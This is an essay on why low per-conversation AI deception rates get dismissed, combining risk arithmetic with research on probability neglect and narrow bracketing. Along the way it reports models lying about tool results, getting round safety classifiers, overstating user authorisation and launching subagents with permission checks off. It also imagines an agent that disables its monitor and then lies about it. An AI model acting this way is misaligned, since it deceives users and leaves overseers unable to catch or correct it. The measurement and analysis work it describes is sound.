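# Why people judge rare AI deception negligible: probability neglect and per-interaction framing

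## How a low deception rate becomes a large number

An AI system deceives when its output gives a user, or someone overseeing the system, a false belief that it had enough information to avoid giving. For example, a chatbot deceives a user if it says it opened a web page when it opened none, but it makes an honest error if it repeats a population figure that was already out of date in its training data. Developers report deception as a share of messages, conversations or tasks, and the reported shares from ordinary use tend to be well below 1 percent.

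A rate like that is easy to dismiss. Two habits encourage this. The first is probability neglect, which means responding to a risk with little regard to how likely it is, and includes treating a small chance as no chance. The second is per-interaction framing, which means judging a repeated risk by its size on one occasion, as drivers do when they leave the seat belt off because a crash on this trip is so unlikely. Most of the research on both habits concerns road accidents, disease, insurance and lotteries, so we have to work out how it applies to AI. But first we need the arithmetic, to establish how much deception such a rate produces.

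A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day and deceives in 0.1 percent of them deceives in 100,000 conversations a day. These numbers are invented, but the rate is within the range developers have measured.

The 0.1 percent is the per-interaction rate, written p: the share of interactions in which deception occurs. The number of interactions over which the rate applies, for one user or for everybody, in a stated period, is the exposure, n. Multiplying them gives the expected count:

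expected count = p × n

For the chatbot that is 0.001 × 100,000,000, or 100,000 deceptions a day and 36.5 million a year.

The cumulative probability is the chance of at least one deception in n interactions. If the chance of deception in one conversation is p, the chance of getting through it undeceived is 1 − p. If conversations are independent of one another, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and whatever is left over is the chance of at least one deception:

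cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each conversation with an AI has a 0.1 percent chance of involving deception, a person who has one conversation a day has about a 31 percent chance of being deceived at least once in a year (1 − 0.999^365). With ten conversations a day, the chance is about 97 percent. It passes 50 percent at the 693rd conversation.

Over short periods, the expected number of deceptions and the probability of at least one are nearly the same. At a rate of one deception per 1,000 conversations, both are about 0.007 for a week of daily conversations. They diverge as exposure grows, because the expected number keeps rising while the probability cannot exceed 1. Someone who has ten conversations a day should expect 3.65 deceptions a year.

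### The user's question and the overseer's

Users can judge their own risk of being deceived from the cumulative probability over their own exposure. A user who has one conversation a day has a 31 percent chance of being deceived at least once this year. An overseer, meaning a developer, a regulator or anyone else responsible for the system as a whole, needs the expected number of deceptions. The cumulative probability is useless to an overseer here because the chatbot gets through 10,000 conversations in under nine seconds, and by then the chance of at least one deception is above 99.99 percent.

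Both answers are correct, though they seem to contradict each other. People go wrong when they use the answer to one question to answer the other. An overseer who thinks "it would hardly ever happen to me" is reasoning like a user without being exposed to the risk as a user is. A user can make the reverse mistake with a headline figure of 100,000 deceptions a day, which is almost no guide to their own risk until they divide it by the 100 million conversations it came from.

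### A share of what?

A deception rate of 0.1 percent means little unless we know whether it is a share of replies, conversations or tasks. Suppose each conversation contains ten replies from the chatbot, a task takes four conversations on average, and every user has one conversation a day. The same percentage then represents very different amounts of deception depending on which unit it refers to.

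| 0.1 percent of... | Units per day | Deceptive units per day |
|---|---|---|
| messages (chatbot replies) | 1 billion | 1,000,000 |
| conversations | 100 million | 100,000 |
| tasks | 25 million | 25,000 |
| user-weeks | about 14.3 million | about 14,300 |

A user-week is one person's use over seven days, and it counts as deceptive if it contains any deception. The highest value is seventy times the lowest.

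The cumulative formula, which again assumes independence, converts a rate of 0.1 percent per message into about 1 percent per ten-reply conversation. The difference is larger in long agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a job in a series of steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the monitored completion, a single output from the model, as its unit. In internal use, the company caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and, more rarely still, launching subagents with permission checks disabled. Together, these events made up fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and the monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. But one job can take a great many completions. At exactly 0.01 percent, a job of 200 completions would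 have about a 2 percent chance of containing such an event. That is an upper limit, since the reported rate is lower and only some of the events involved a false statement, but people would probably react differently to 2 percent of jobs than to 0.01 percent of completions.

### When deceptions cluster

Independence is the weakest assumption in all of this. Deceptions probably bunch together, in certain topics, among certain users and in certain weeks.

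Clustering does not change the expected number of deceptions. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the events are related, so a 0.1 percent rate across 100 million conversations gives an expected 100,000 deceptions however they are distributed. Clustering does change how many people are deceived. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users who each have one conversation a day. If the risk is the same for everyone, about 31 million of them meet at least one deception in a year. Now suppose instead that 1 percent of users face a 10 percent rate because of what they ask about, and the rest face none. The overall rate is still 0.1 percent and the expected yearly count is still 36.5 million, but only a million people are deceived, about 36 times each on average. The 31 percent figure then applies to no one, since the yearly chance of being deceived is zero for most users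 and nearly 100 percent for that million.

Whenever some users are deceived at higher rates than others, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the share of users who are deceived at least once. Without any assumption about how deceptions depend on one another, the chance that a user who has one interaction a day is deceived during a year could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if the same users were deceived every day, to 36.5 percent, if no user were deceived more than once.

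Some evidence suggests that deception bunches by topic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to leave the user with distorted beliefs about reality. They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The wider problem they were studying, loss of users' autonomy, was much more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. They also note that low rates still produce meaningful absolute numbers at the scale of AI use. Their measure is broader than deception, since it includes cases where a chatbot endorses a delusion the user already had, and it records potential rather than beliefs that users went on to hold. Still, deception may well be more common in the same topics.

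Cases can cluster even more heavily by customer. Anthropic planned a safeguard that would have weakened its model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user, but dropped the plan within 48 hours. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to an estimate the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations sent no more than their proportional share of requests, about 30 percent of their traffic would have been affected. Although the developer would have been responsible for this concealment, the same arithmetic applies to deception by a model.

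### A measured rate

Most published deception rates come from tests, so multiplying them by real traffic gives a meaningless number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, says that the company chose the coding tasks in its deception test because they tend to elicit dishonesty, and that it does not expect the rates to match those in production.

A usable deception rate has to come from ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way to approximate this before release. OpenAI took conversations that users had held with the previous model, removed identifying information and the last reply, and had GPT-5.4 write a new reply. An automated grader then labelled the new replies to forecast how the model would behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared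 a revised set of these forecasts with how GPT-5.4 behaved in ChatGPT. They fixed the revised forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

One of their categories is "lying about tools", which covers replies that misstate what a tool returned or invent results and attribute them to a tool. This fits the definition of deception above fairly well, because the tool's output, or its absence, is visible in the model's context. Across about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, the rate was 206.8 per 100,000 assistant turns, or roughly one reply in 480, compared with a forecast of 198.2 per 100,000.

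Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for deception by reading each reply together with its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The sample was large enough that chance alone would move the rate by only about 11 per 100,000 either way. Grader errors matter more. If the grader wrongly flagged one honest reply in a thousand, false alarms would make up nearly half of the 206.8 per 100,000, while lies that left no trace in the reasoning would push the true rate up. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

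The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, the coding product Codex and all use through OpenAI's API, so applying the rate of 206.8 per 100,000 turns to all of OpenAI's traffic would be a guess. The rate also changes over time. The previous model, GPT-5.2, lied about tools 65 times per 100,000 turns, about a third as often. Across the tracked behaviours, rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

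The forecasts also have errors, which matter to anyone who must decide before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors of roughly ten times that. For GPT-5.4, the largest miss was a factor of 21, on a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion replies a day, as in the table above, a behaviour just under that rate could occur nearly 5,000 times a day without showing up in the forecast.

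OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast about 30 percent less misrepresentation of completed work than in GPT-5.5, and 10 percent less concealed uncertainty. Improvements like these are getting harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor in most tests and is less likely to put incriminating material in its chain of thought. Either change would lower the misbehavior rate recorded by a grader that relies on the chain of thought.

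The hypothetical rate of 0.1 percent per conversation therefore looks low, if anything. At 206.8 lies about tools per 100,000 turns, a conversation with five replies would have about a 1 percent chance of containing one, assuming the replies are independent and the grader is right. However, the category groups a fib about one search result with an invented medical source, and much of the disagreement is about severity.

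### Getting the count wrong, and not minding it

Someone who calls the chatbot's 0.1 percent deception rate negligible may have the count wrong. If they think it means a few hundred deceptions a day, multiplying the rate by 100 million daily conversations corrects them. Another person may know that the count is 100,000 and still call the rate negligible, because they think nearly all of the deceptions are a chatbot overstating how carefully it checked something, and that users gain far more from the other 99.9 million conversations than they lose in these. That person's arithmetic is right. They may be wrong about how serious the deceptions are, but showing this would take evidence about harm.

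Telling people the count and seeing who changes their mind is only a partial test for separating the two. A person may change their mind because they have learned something, or because 36.5 million is an alarming number regardless of what is being counted.

There is also a respectable argument for the considered view. If the average conversation does more good than harm, then 100 million of them do too. Benefits and harms grow in proportion, so the number of conversations doesn't affect whether the system is worth using. That seems right when the choice is between this chatbot and no chatbot, at least if the harms simply add up and fall on the same people who get the benefits.

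Judging deception by its rate per conversation fails when developers decide whether to pay for a repair, the choice they face most often, because the cost of a repair mostly does not grow with use. Suppose a one-off fix costs $5 million and halves a chatbot's 0.1 percent deception rate. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the fix prevents about 18 million deceptions in its first year, at about 27 cents each. If it has 100 conversations a day, the fix prevents about 18, at about $274,000 each.

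## Probability neglect and the treatment of small chances as zero

A developer who calculates that a repair costs 27 cents per deception has multiplied by the 0.1 percent probability. People often treat small probabilities more crudely. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a possible harm stirs intense emotion, people focus on the harm and pay little attention to its likelihood. Most of his examples are overreactions, such as travellers who refuse to fly after a crash while admitting that the risk is tiny, or residents near a waste site whom officials cannot reassure.

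Sunstein adds that people who neglect probability may also treat some risks as nonexistent, even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. The term therefore covers two opposite mistakes, overreacting to a small risk and ignoring it, and does not by itself predict which one a person will make. If we say that regulators will dismiss a 0.1 percent deception rate because of probability neglect, we have labeled the dismissal but not explained it. To explain it, we need to know why people dismiss some small risks and panic about others, and which kind of case AI deception is. None of the experiments below involved AI, so we can only infer how they apply to it.

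### Shocks and cash

Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. Other participants faced a chance of a $20 penalty instead. These were the median answers:

| Chance of the bad outcome | Payment to avoid losing $20 | Payment to avoid the shock |
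|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 | $7 |
| 99 percent | $18 | $10 |

People would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid the penalty when the outcome was nearly certain, but seven times as much when it was unlikely. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount they would pay to avoid it by less than half.

The median participant offered a dollar to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, an expected loss of 20 cents, so people overpaid for the dull risk too. The results show only that concern fell a long way as the probability fell when there was no dread, not that people dismiss small risks of dull harms.

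Another study from the same paper tested the same theory and failed to replicate. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1 percent chance of getting the prize they chose, 70 percent chose the kiss; when the prize was certain, 35 percent did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people, and 47 percent chose the kiss when the chance was 1 percent, compared with 51 percent when it was certain, a tiny difference in the opposite direction. This weakens the general claim that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability, but it doesn't refute the result about shocks, because the kiss study tested hope. The page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's findings.

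Sunstein asked 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the average offer rose from $71 for a risk of one in a million to $194 for one in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the offer rose from $133 to $241. The increases of 173 percent and 81 percent fit the pattern he predicted, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Makani and colleagues (2024) cite more favourable evidence from a series of laboratory studies, in which people made worse decisions about emotional outcomes, such as the side effects of medication, than about unemotional ones. The contrast is probably real in some settings, but asking people what they would pay to avoid imaginary shocks is weak evidence of how anyone will treat a chatbot.

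### Insurance against rare losses

Experiments on insurance give better evidence that people dismiss small chances. Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1977) described one in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, in which people played an elaborate farm-management game. Among many other decisions, players chose whether to insure against each of five natural hazards. Rarer hazards carried larger losses, so that the probability times the loss was always $495, and every policy cost $500.

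| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | $247,500 | 33 percent |
| 1 percent | $49,500 | 45 percent |
| 5 percent | $9,900 | 52 percent |
| 10 percent | $4,950 | 49 percent |
| 25 percent | $1,980 | 73 percent |

Two-thirds of players did not insure against the largest loss, which would have meant losing the farm. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that traditional economic theories of insurance predict the opposite, because they assume people most want protection from rare losses they could not bear. Theil writes in *To Insure or not to Insure* that later studies found a somewhat smaller effect.

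The 1977 paper discusses two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Or the pain of a loss may grow more slowly than the loss, so that losing $247,500 feels less than 125 times as bad as losing $1,980, and a small chance of the larger loss seems worth taking. The farm game cannot distinguish between these explanations because the rarest loss was always the largest. With AI, a threshold would make people ignore rare deceptions whether they were trivial or grave. The second explanation applies mainly to large losses, so it would not account for indifference to a chatbot's fib about a web page.

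In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had subjects bid real money for insurance against a fixed $4 loss, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids stayed near the expected loss until the probability fell to 1 percent, where some subjects bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of four cents. Four cents is too small an amount to support much of a conclusion, but the same split appeared when the experimenters raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

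This favours a threshold, because if losses hurt people less than in proportion to their size, average bids should also have fallen below the expected loss at the higher probabilities. But a threshold explains only half of the result, since the people who did not ignore the 1 percent chance paid far too much to remove it. The split is also a problem for surveys of opinion about AI deception, because a moderate average could come from a group with hardly any moderates.

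Small stakes don't seem to be the cause. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports much the same pattern in an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. Many participants would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Participants were less likely to offer nothing when the probability was vague than when the experimenters stated it exactly. If that holds for AI, a developer who publishes a precise deception rate of 0.1 percent may make the risk easier to dismiss than one who admits to not knowing the rate.

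### Telling small probabilities apart

A person might take a small risk seriously and still be unable to tell it from one a hundred times smaller. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave each participant one figure for the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, the average insurance premium people would pay did not differ between risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. It was also about the same for risks of one in 650, one in 6,300 and one in 68,000.

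A risk of one in 650 is about 0.15 percent, which is in the range of the deception rates at issue here. If people read those rates in the same way, someone who saw a single published figure would be about as worried by deception in 0.15 percent of conversations as in 0.0015 percent. Developers would get little credit for cutting deception a hundredfold and little blame for letting it rise by as much. This failing differs from dismissal because people could be treating either the larger risk as if it were the smaller one or the smaller as if it were the larger.

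Kunreuther and colleagues explain the result by evaluability, the idea that a number means little to people who have nothing to compare it with. Most people would choose a risk of 4 in 100,000 over one of 7 in 100,000 if they saw both, but either one alone seems small. Even direct comparison helps only somewhat. In a study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20 percent more to reduce their risk by 12 in 100,000 than to reduce it by 4 in 100,000, although a proportional payment would have been three times as much.

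Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people needed fairly rich context, especially other scenarios at known points on the probability scale that call up their own sense of risk. For a chatbot that overstates how much it has checked, a useful comparison would be how often human research assistants claim to have read a source they only skimmed. Without such a comparison, people may read both "0.1 percent" and "0.001 percent" as "hardly ever".

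Sunstein cautions that most of these findings come from hypothetical questions, and that markets may correct some of the neglect, since a few attentive buyers can move prices for everyone. Car prices, for example, reflect differences in the probability of serious harm. Buyers of AI systems could exert similar pressure, but only if developers published deception rates in comparable units. At present, one company may report a share of replies and another a share of completions.

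### Why a small chance becomes no chance

The simplest explanation is limited attention. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, wrote that people have "a finite reservoir of concern" and must ignore many unlikely threats to lead productive lives. We all disregard the risk of falling elevators and bursting dams. When the researchers asked people about their insurance decisions, in the laboratory and in surveys of homeowners, the answers showed that people were disinclined to worry about low-probability hazards. A safety team presumably has a similar limit. It has to divide its time between deception that occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations and failures that occur in 5 percent, and dismissing problems as rare is a quick way to shorten its list.

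From outside, this rationing would look like a threshold of concern. A person would consider risks above the threshold, perhaps too anxiously, and ignore those below it. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that otherwise rational people could behave this way. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort that may not be worth making, so people don't look into it and don't insure. This seems to describe a user who never looks up a chatbot's deception rate. But the effort of finding the probability cannot fully explain the neglect, because many participants in the large-stakes insurance experiment offered nothing even when they were given the exact probability.

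There is also no single threshold to compare with 0.1 percent. In the farm game, the share of players who bought insurance fell fairly gradually as hazards became rarer, and a third insured against even the rarest one. McClelland and colleagues' subjects disagreed about the same 1 percent chance. The threshold appears to vary between people and between hazards, since the median person would pay $7 to escape a 1 percent chance of a shock. Still, 0.1 percent is half the lowest probability in the farm game and a tenth of the lowest in the bidding experiment. If people treat the chance of deception in their next conversation like the chance of a flood in the game, we should expect many to ignore it.

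Sunstein connects thresholds with a habit of sorting situations into "safe" and "unsafe". People will pay much more to reduce a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3 percent, although the reduction is the same. No developer can credibly offer a deception rate of zero, so developers can offer only the kind of improvement people value less. If most users already regard a system as honest, making it deceive less often will not raise their opinion of it.

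The farm game results have another explanation besides the neglect of small probabilities. Slovic and colleagues found that people think of insurance as an investment and like to get something back for their premiums. A policy against a 25 percent hazard pays out often enough to seem worthwhile. To the extent that this drove players' choices, the gap between 33 and 73 percent exaggerates how much they ignored rare events. But the same attitude could do real damage in AI development, where nobody receives a payment when a safeguard prevents a deception.

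Emotion can produce dismissal as well as alarm. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) describes the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a technology's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. In the original experiments, by Finucane and colleagues, telling people that a technology had greater benefits led them to judge its risks as lower. This finding has held up better than the one about film stars, and the paper reports replicating it in two well-powered studies covering three technologies. It suggests that people who find a chatbot useful, including most of those who build it, will tend to see its deceptions as less dangerous than people who dislike it do, even if both groups know how often it deceives. It would also explain some of the alarm among people who dislike it.

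However, people's feelings about a risk can differ from their decisions about it. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed that emotion has a role in risky choices that theories based on calculation leave out. Sunstein cites a study from their review in which the probability of a loss changed what people would pay for risky investments but hardly changed how worried they said they were. So an engineer who feels nothing about a 0.1 percent deception rate may still budget for it sensibly.

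The last mechanism is that people judge a risk by how easily they can imagine it. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They judged that accidents kill as many people as diseases, when diseases kill about 15 times as many. The causes people underestimated tended to be unspectacular, to kill one person at a time and to be common in non-fatal form. A chatbot's small lies closely fit that description, because each one reaches a single user, who usually doesn't notice, and most do little harm.

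Sunstein distinguishes this from probability neglect. A vivid example can make an event seem more likely, or it can make people stop caring how likely it is. If a developer has published a deception rate and people believe it, a lack of vivid examples shouldn't lower their estimate of the rate, but it may keep them from worrying about it. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* proposes countering underreaction by reminding people of cases in which things went wrong. This probably works, but it does so by provoking the same emotion that leads people to overreact.

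### Two deceptions at the same rate

Suppose two deceptions each happen in one task out of 1,000. In the first, a chatbot tells a user it has read a whole report when it has read only the summary. In the second, an AI agent turns off the software that monitors its actions, then tells its overseer that the monitor is still running.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Sandman and colleagues, summarised by Sunstein, that compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, and from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into houses and mostly does not. When the risks were identical, people in the nuclear waste condition perceived a much greater threat and were far more inclined to act. Outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, and nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold increase even after the researchers gave people comparisons with normal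 risk levels. People who were angry about a risk responded the same way whether it was one in 100,000 or one in a million.

The overstated reading is like the radon, and the disabled monitor is like the nuclear waste. People would mostly dismiss the overstated reading. The disabled monitor involves a culprit, betrayal and an obvious worst case, so many people would probably be nearly as alarmed if it happened in one task out of a million as if it happened far more often. This is an inference, and it depends on the audience. Someone who doesn't know what a monitor is for may take the disabled monitor for a technical fault, while a lawyer who has filed a brief with a false citation may find the overstated reading vivid enough to be alarming.

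Reacting differently to the two cases can be reasonable, because the harms differ. An agent that hides the loss of a monitor removes the means of catching whatever it does next. The lie may also be a warning. Slovic and colleagues found that people judge an accident as more serious when it seems to signal that similar or worse ones could follow, and a single lie about a monitor could reasonably change an overseer's view of the whole system. A chatbot that exaggerates its reading gives less reason for such a change. To call the stronger reaction probability neglect, a critic would have to show that people are ignoring probability, not just that they react more strongly.

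An experiment could test this by showing each participant one of the two deceptions, at a rate of either one in 1,000 tasks or one in 100,000, and asking how much a developer should spend to eliminate it. If people attend to probability, they should want to spend far less at the lower rate for both deceptions. If they dismiss the overstated reading and panic about the monitor, their answers should be low for the reading and high for the monitor at both rates. The experiment would need many more participants than Sunstein's 83 students, and the researchers would have to examine the spread of answers as well as the averages.

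Researchers would also have to decide whom to ask. In the insurance experiments, people chose whether to protect themselves against a loss that had a small chance of happening to them. The user of a chatbot is in much the same position. A developer is not, because it pays for the safeguard while its users bear most of the loss, so a developer who offers to pay nothing for it may just be saving money. An overseer of 100 million daily conversations doesn't face a small chance at all. Sunstein makes this point about regulators: an individual may be sensible to ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them can be expected to suffer the harm. A threshold of concern would affect an overseer's judgment only if the overseer had first thought of the risk per conversation.

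## Judging one interaction at a time

Per-interaction framing means thinking about a repeated risk as if it came up once. People tend to do this even when they face the risk, or are responsible for it, thousands of times. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, call this narrow bracketing, which means making each choice in isolation. A person who brackets broadly assesses the consequences of many choices together.

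A smoker who thinks only about the next cigarette, for example, weighs a few minutes of pleasure against a harm too small to notice. But a pack a day adds up to 7,300 cigarettes a year, and their combined harm is large enough to notice and worry about.

Read and colleagues reviewed research on many kinds of decision and concluded that people often fail to bracket broadly even when they could. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, measured how common this is in experiments where people chose investments, divided money between others and shopped with a budget. Between 40 and 43 percent of participants made choices that fitted narrow bracketing, and between 0 and 16 percent made choices that fitted broad bracketing. Many fitted neither exactly, but once the researchers allowed for how precise each theory's predictions were, narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of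 participants. None of these choices involved a rare harm, so the experiments show that narrow bracketing is common but not how it affects people's judgments of small risks.

### One trip and 40,000 trips

Slovic and colleagues used the idea in 1978 to explain why few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million killed the person making it and one in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. If every trip is equally risky and independent of the rest, the chance of dying in a crash over those 50 years is about 1 percent, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33 percent.

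In principle, a driver shouldn't need the lifetime figures to decide whether to wear a seat belt. Suppose a young driver has 50 years left to live and a belt halves the chance of being killed. Leaving it off for one trip then shortens the driver's life by an average of nearly four minutes (50 years divided by seven million), while buckling up takes a few seconds. The belt is as worthwhile on one trip as on 40,000, because the time spent buckling up and the expected life saved both scale with the number of trips. Narrow bracketing does harm because it presents people with a risk, one in 3.5 million, so small that they may treat it as zero while still noticing the few seconds.

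The researchers recruited 38 men and 41 women through a University of Oregon newspaper to test whether considering risk over many trips would change people's minds. Most were students, and the median age was 21. One group saw the risks of a single trip and the other saw the risks over 40,000 trips.

| | Single-trip group | Lifetime group |
|---|---|---|
| Argument shown with the figures | Belts are unnecessary, because the effort is unlikely to be repaid | Belts are important, because the effort is likely to be repaid |
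| Expected the information to change their belt use | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54 percent | 78 percent |

Before seeing any figures, the two groups had not differed in how often they said they wore belts or in how effective they thought belts were. When everyone later saw both sets of figures and both arguments, 80 percent found the lifetime argument more convincing.

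The second row of the table shows a serious weakness. The researchers told one group that belts were unnecessary and the other that belts were important, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the numbers and how much from the advocacy. A fair test would have given each group its figures without an argument. The study also relied on participants' predictions of what they would do, made shortly after they read a case for doing it, rather than measuring their behaviour. The researchers wrote that they had no assurance that the new attitudes would last or affect anyone's driving.

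The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a chatbot deceives in 0.1 percent of conversations, deception is 100 times as likely in one conversation as a disabling injury was in one car trip. A person who has one conversation a day then has a 31 percent chance of being deceived at least once in a year, close to the 33 percent chance that a driver had of a disabling injury over 50 years. Most deceptions are far less serious than a disabling injury, so comparing the two figures without considering the harm would be badly misleading.

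### What drivers did afterwards

In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) tested whether the lifetime figures would change behaviour. They randomly assigned 285 people aged 18 to 23 to eight groups. Four groups got a message in which a narrator told drivers that they would each make more than 45,000 trips in a lifetime and that one in three of them would be seriously injured. Each of these groups got the message on either videotape or audio tape, with or without a request to promise to buckle up. A fifth group received all four versions, then telephoned 16 times over the next month to hear the message again, at $2 a call. Two other groups watched films, one of crash survivors praising seat belts and one about drunk driving, and the last group got no message.

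Participants drove to two sessions a month apart. Each time, someone posing as a parking attendant noted whether they were wearing seat belts when they arrived and left.

| Group | Wearing belts at first arrival | Wearing belts at last departure | Share reporting more use minus share reporting less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime message in one version (average of four groups) | 17 percent | 27 percent | +15 |
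| Lifetime message, repeated for a month | 9 percent | 26 percent | +28 |
| Crash-survivor film | 16 percent | 32 percent | +6 |
| Drunk-driving film | 15 percent | 34 percent | +14 |
| No message | 6 percent | 30 percent | −2 |

Belt use across the whole sample roughly doubled, from 14.4 to 28.5 percent, but Schwalm and Slovic could not attribute the rise to any message, and it was largest in the group that received none. The lifetime message did better in the self-reports. People who heard it repeatedly were the most likely to say they wore belts more often, and a month later they were more worried about being injured or killed than at the start. The group with no message reported slightly less belt use than before, while the attendant recorded five times as many of them wearing belts.

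That mismatch weakens the 1978 result, which rested only on what people said they expected to do. Forgetting doesn't explain the mismatch. When asked a month later how many people are seriously injured over a lifetime of driving, 87 percent of those who had received one version of the message correctly chose one in three, as did 97 percent of those who had heard it repeatedly. Yet they did not wear seat belts detectably more than people who had never been given the figure.

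However, the group with no message was a poor comparison because the researchers had already encouraged it to bracket broadly. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire about seat belts that asked them to estimate how many people in 1,000 would be seriously injured, and how many killed, over a lifetime of driving. It also asked whether they agreed that the effort of wearing a belt would eventually prove worthwhile, which is close to the argument the lifetime group had read in 1978.

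Schwalm and Slovic suspected that the questionnaire had raised belt use, so they repeated the procedure with 30 other people and a questionnaire about video games. One of the 30 arrived wearing a belt, and nobody's belt use changed between arriving and leaving. This suggests that the seat-belt questions had some effect, though people who knew they were in a seat-belt study may also have guessed why an attendant was looking into their cars. The groups were also small, and in a group of 35, a difference of ten percentage points is three or four people.

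So the follow-up neither supports nor refutes the idea that a longer view changes behaviour, but it shows how much self-reports can differ from what people do. If a survey found that users promised to check a chatbot's claims more often after learning their yearly risk of being deceived, the promise would be weak evidence that they would do so. A log of how often they opened the sources the chatbot cited would be far better evidence.

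### Flood insurance with money at stake

Stronger evidence came decades later from a series of six experiments on flood insurance. In the typical version, participants received an endowment worth $95 and decided, in each of 15 rounds, whether to pay a premium or take a 1 percent chance of losing 100 times as much. One participant in 100, chosen by lottery, was paid according to these decisions. Some participants learned that the chance of a flood was 1 percent in a year, while others learned the equivalent 26 percent chance of at least one flood in 30 years.

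Among 2,076 people, the 30-year figure raised the share buying insurance in the first round by about 15 percentage points. The gap lasted through all 15 rounds, although participants learned after each round whether a flood had happened, and usually none had. The gap was smaller, about 6 points, among people recruited from flood-prone American counties, perhaps because 72 percent of those who saw the one-year figure were buying insurance anyway. Among this group, the gap disappeared in the round right after a flood.

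These experiments avoid the main flaws of the seat-belt studies. The researchers gave participants a number without arguing for either choice, and they recorded decisions that could cost money. But the premium equalled the expected loss, so buying insurance was no better on average than declining it. A sceptic could say that the 30-year figure simply frightened people who mistook 26 percent for the chance of a flood in the coming round.

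One group saw both figures, which helps to test this objection. If people used the 30-year figure only to guess at the yearly one, showing them both should have removed the 30-year figure's effect. Instead, purchases in this group were 3 points above the one-year group and 2 points below the 30-year group. The researchers had not planned this analysis and the differences are small, so this is only weak evidence that the 30-year figure partly informs people and partly alarms them.

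The length of the period made little difference. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the same yearly risk as 5 percent over 5 years, 10 percent over 10, 26 percent over 30 or 87 percent over 200. Each description raised first-round purchases by 14 to 17 points over the one-year figure, with no reliable difference among them. People may have mainly needed a number large enough to take seriously, or they may have discounted the larger probabilities because those came with longer periods. The sixth experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because people bought more insurance as the probability rose when the period stayed at 10 years.

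Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out in a summary of the research that presenting a 0.1 percent yearly risk as 1 percent over a decade may not be enough to change behaviour, and that insurers might have to present it as 18 percent over 200 years. Few homeowners plan that far ahead, but a chatbot user who has one conversation a day reaches 200 in under seven months. If each conversation carries a 0.1 percent risk of deception, the user has an 18 percent chance of being deceived within a period they care about. Over ten conversations, the risk is still only 1 percent and may seem as negligible as it did for one.

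### Getting the total wrong

People are bad at working out how a small risk adds up over repeated exposures. The flood experimenters did this calculation for their participants, but developers who publish a deception rate per message or per conversation leave it to the reader.

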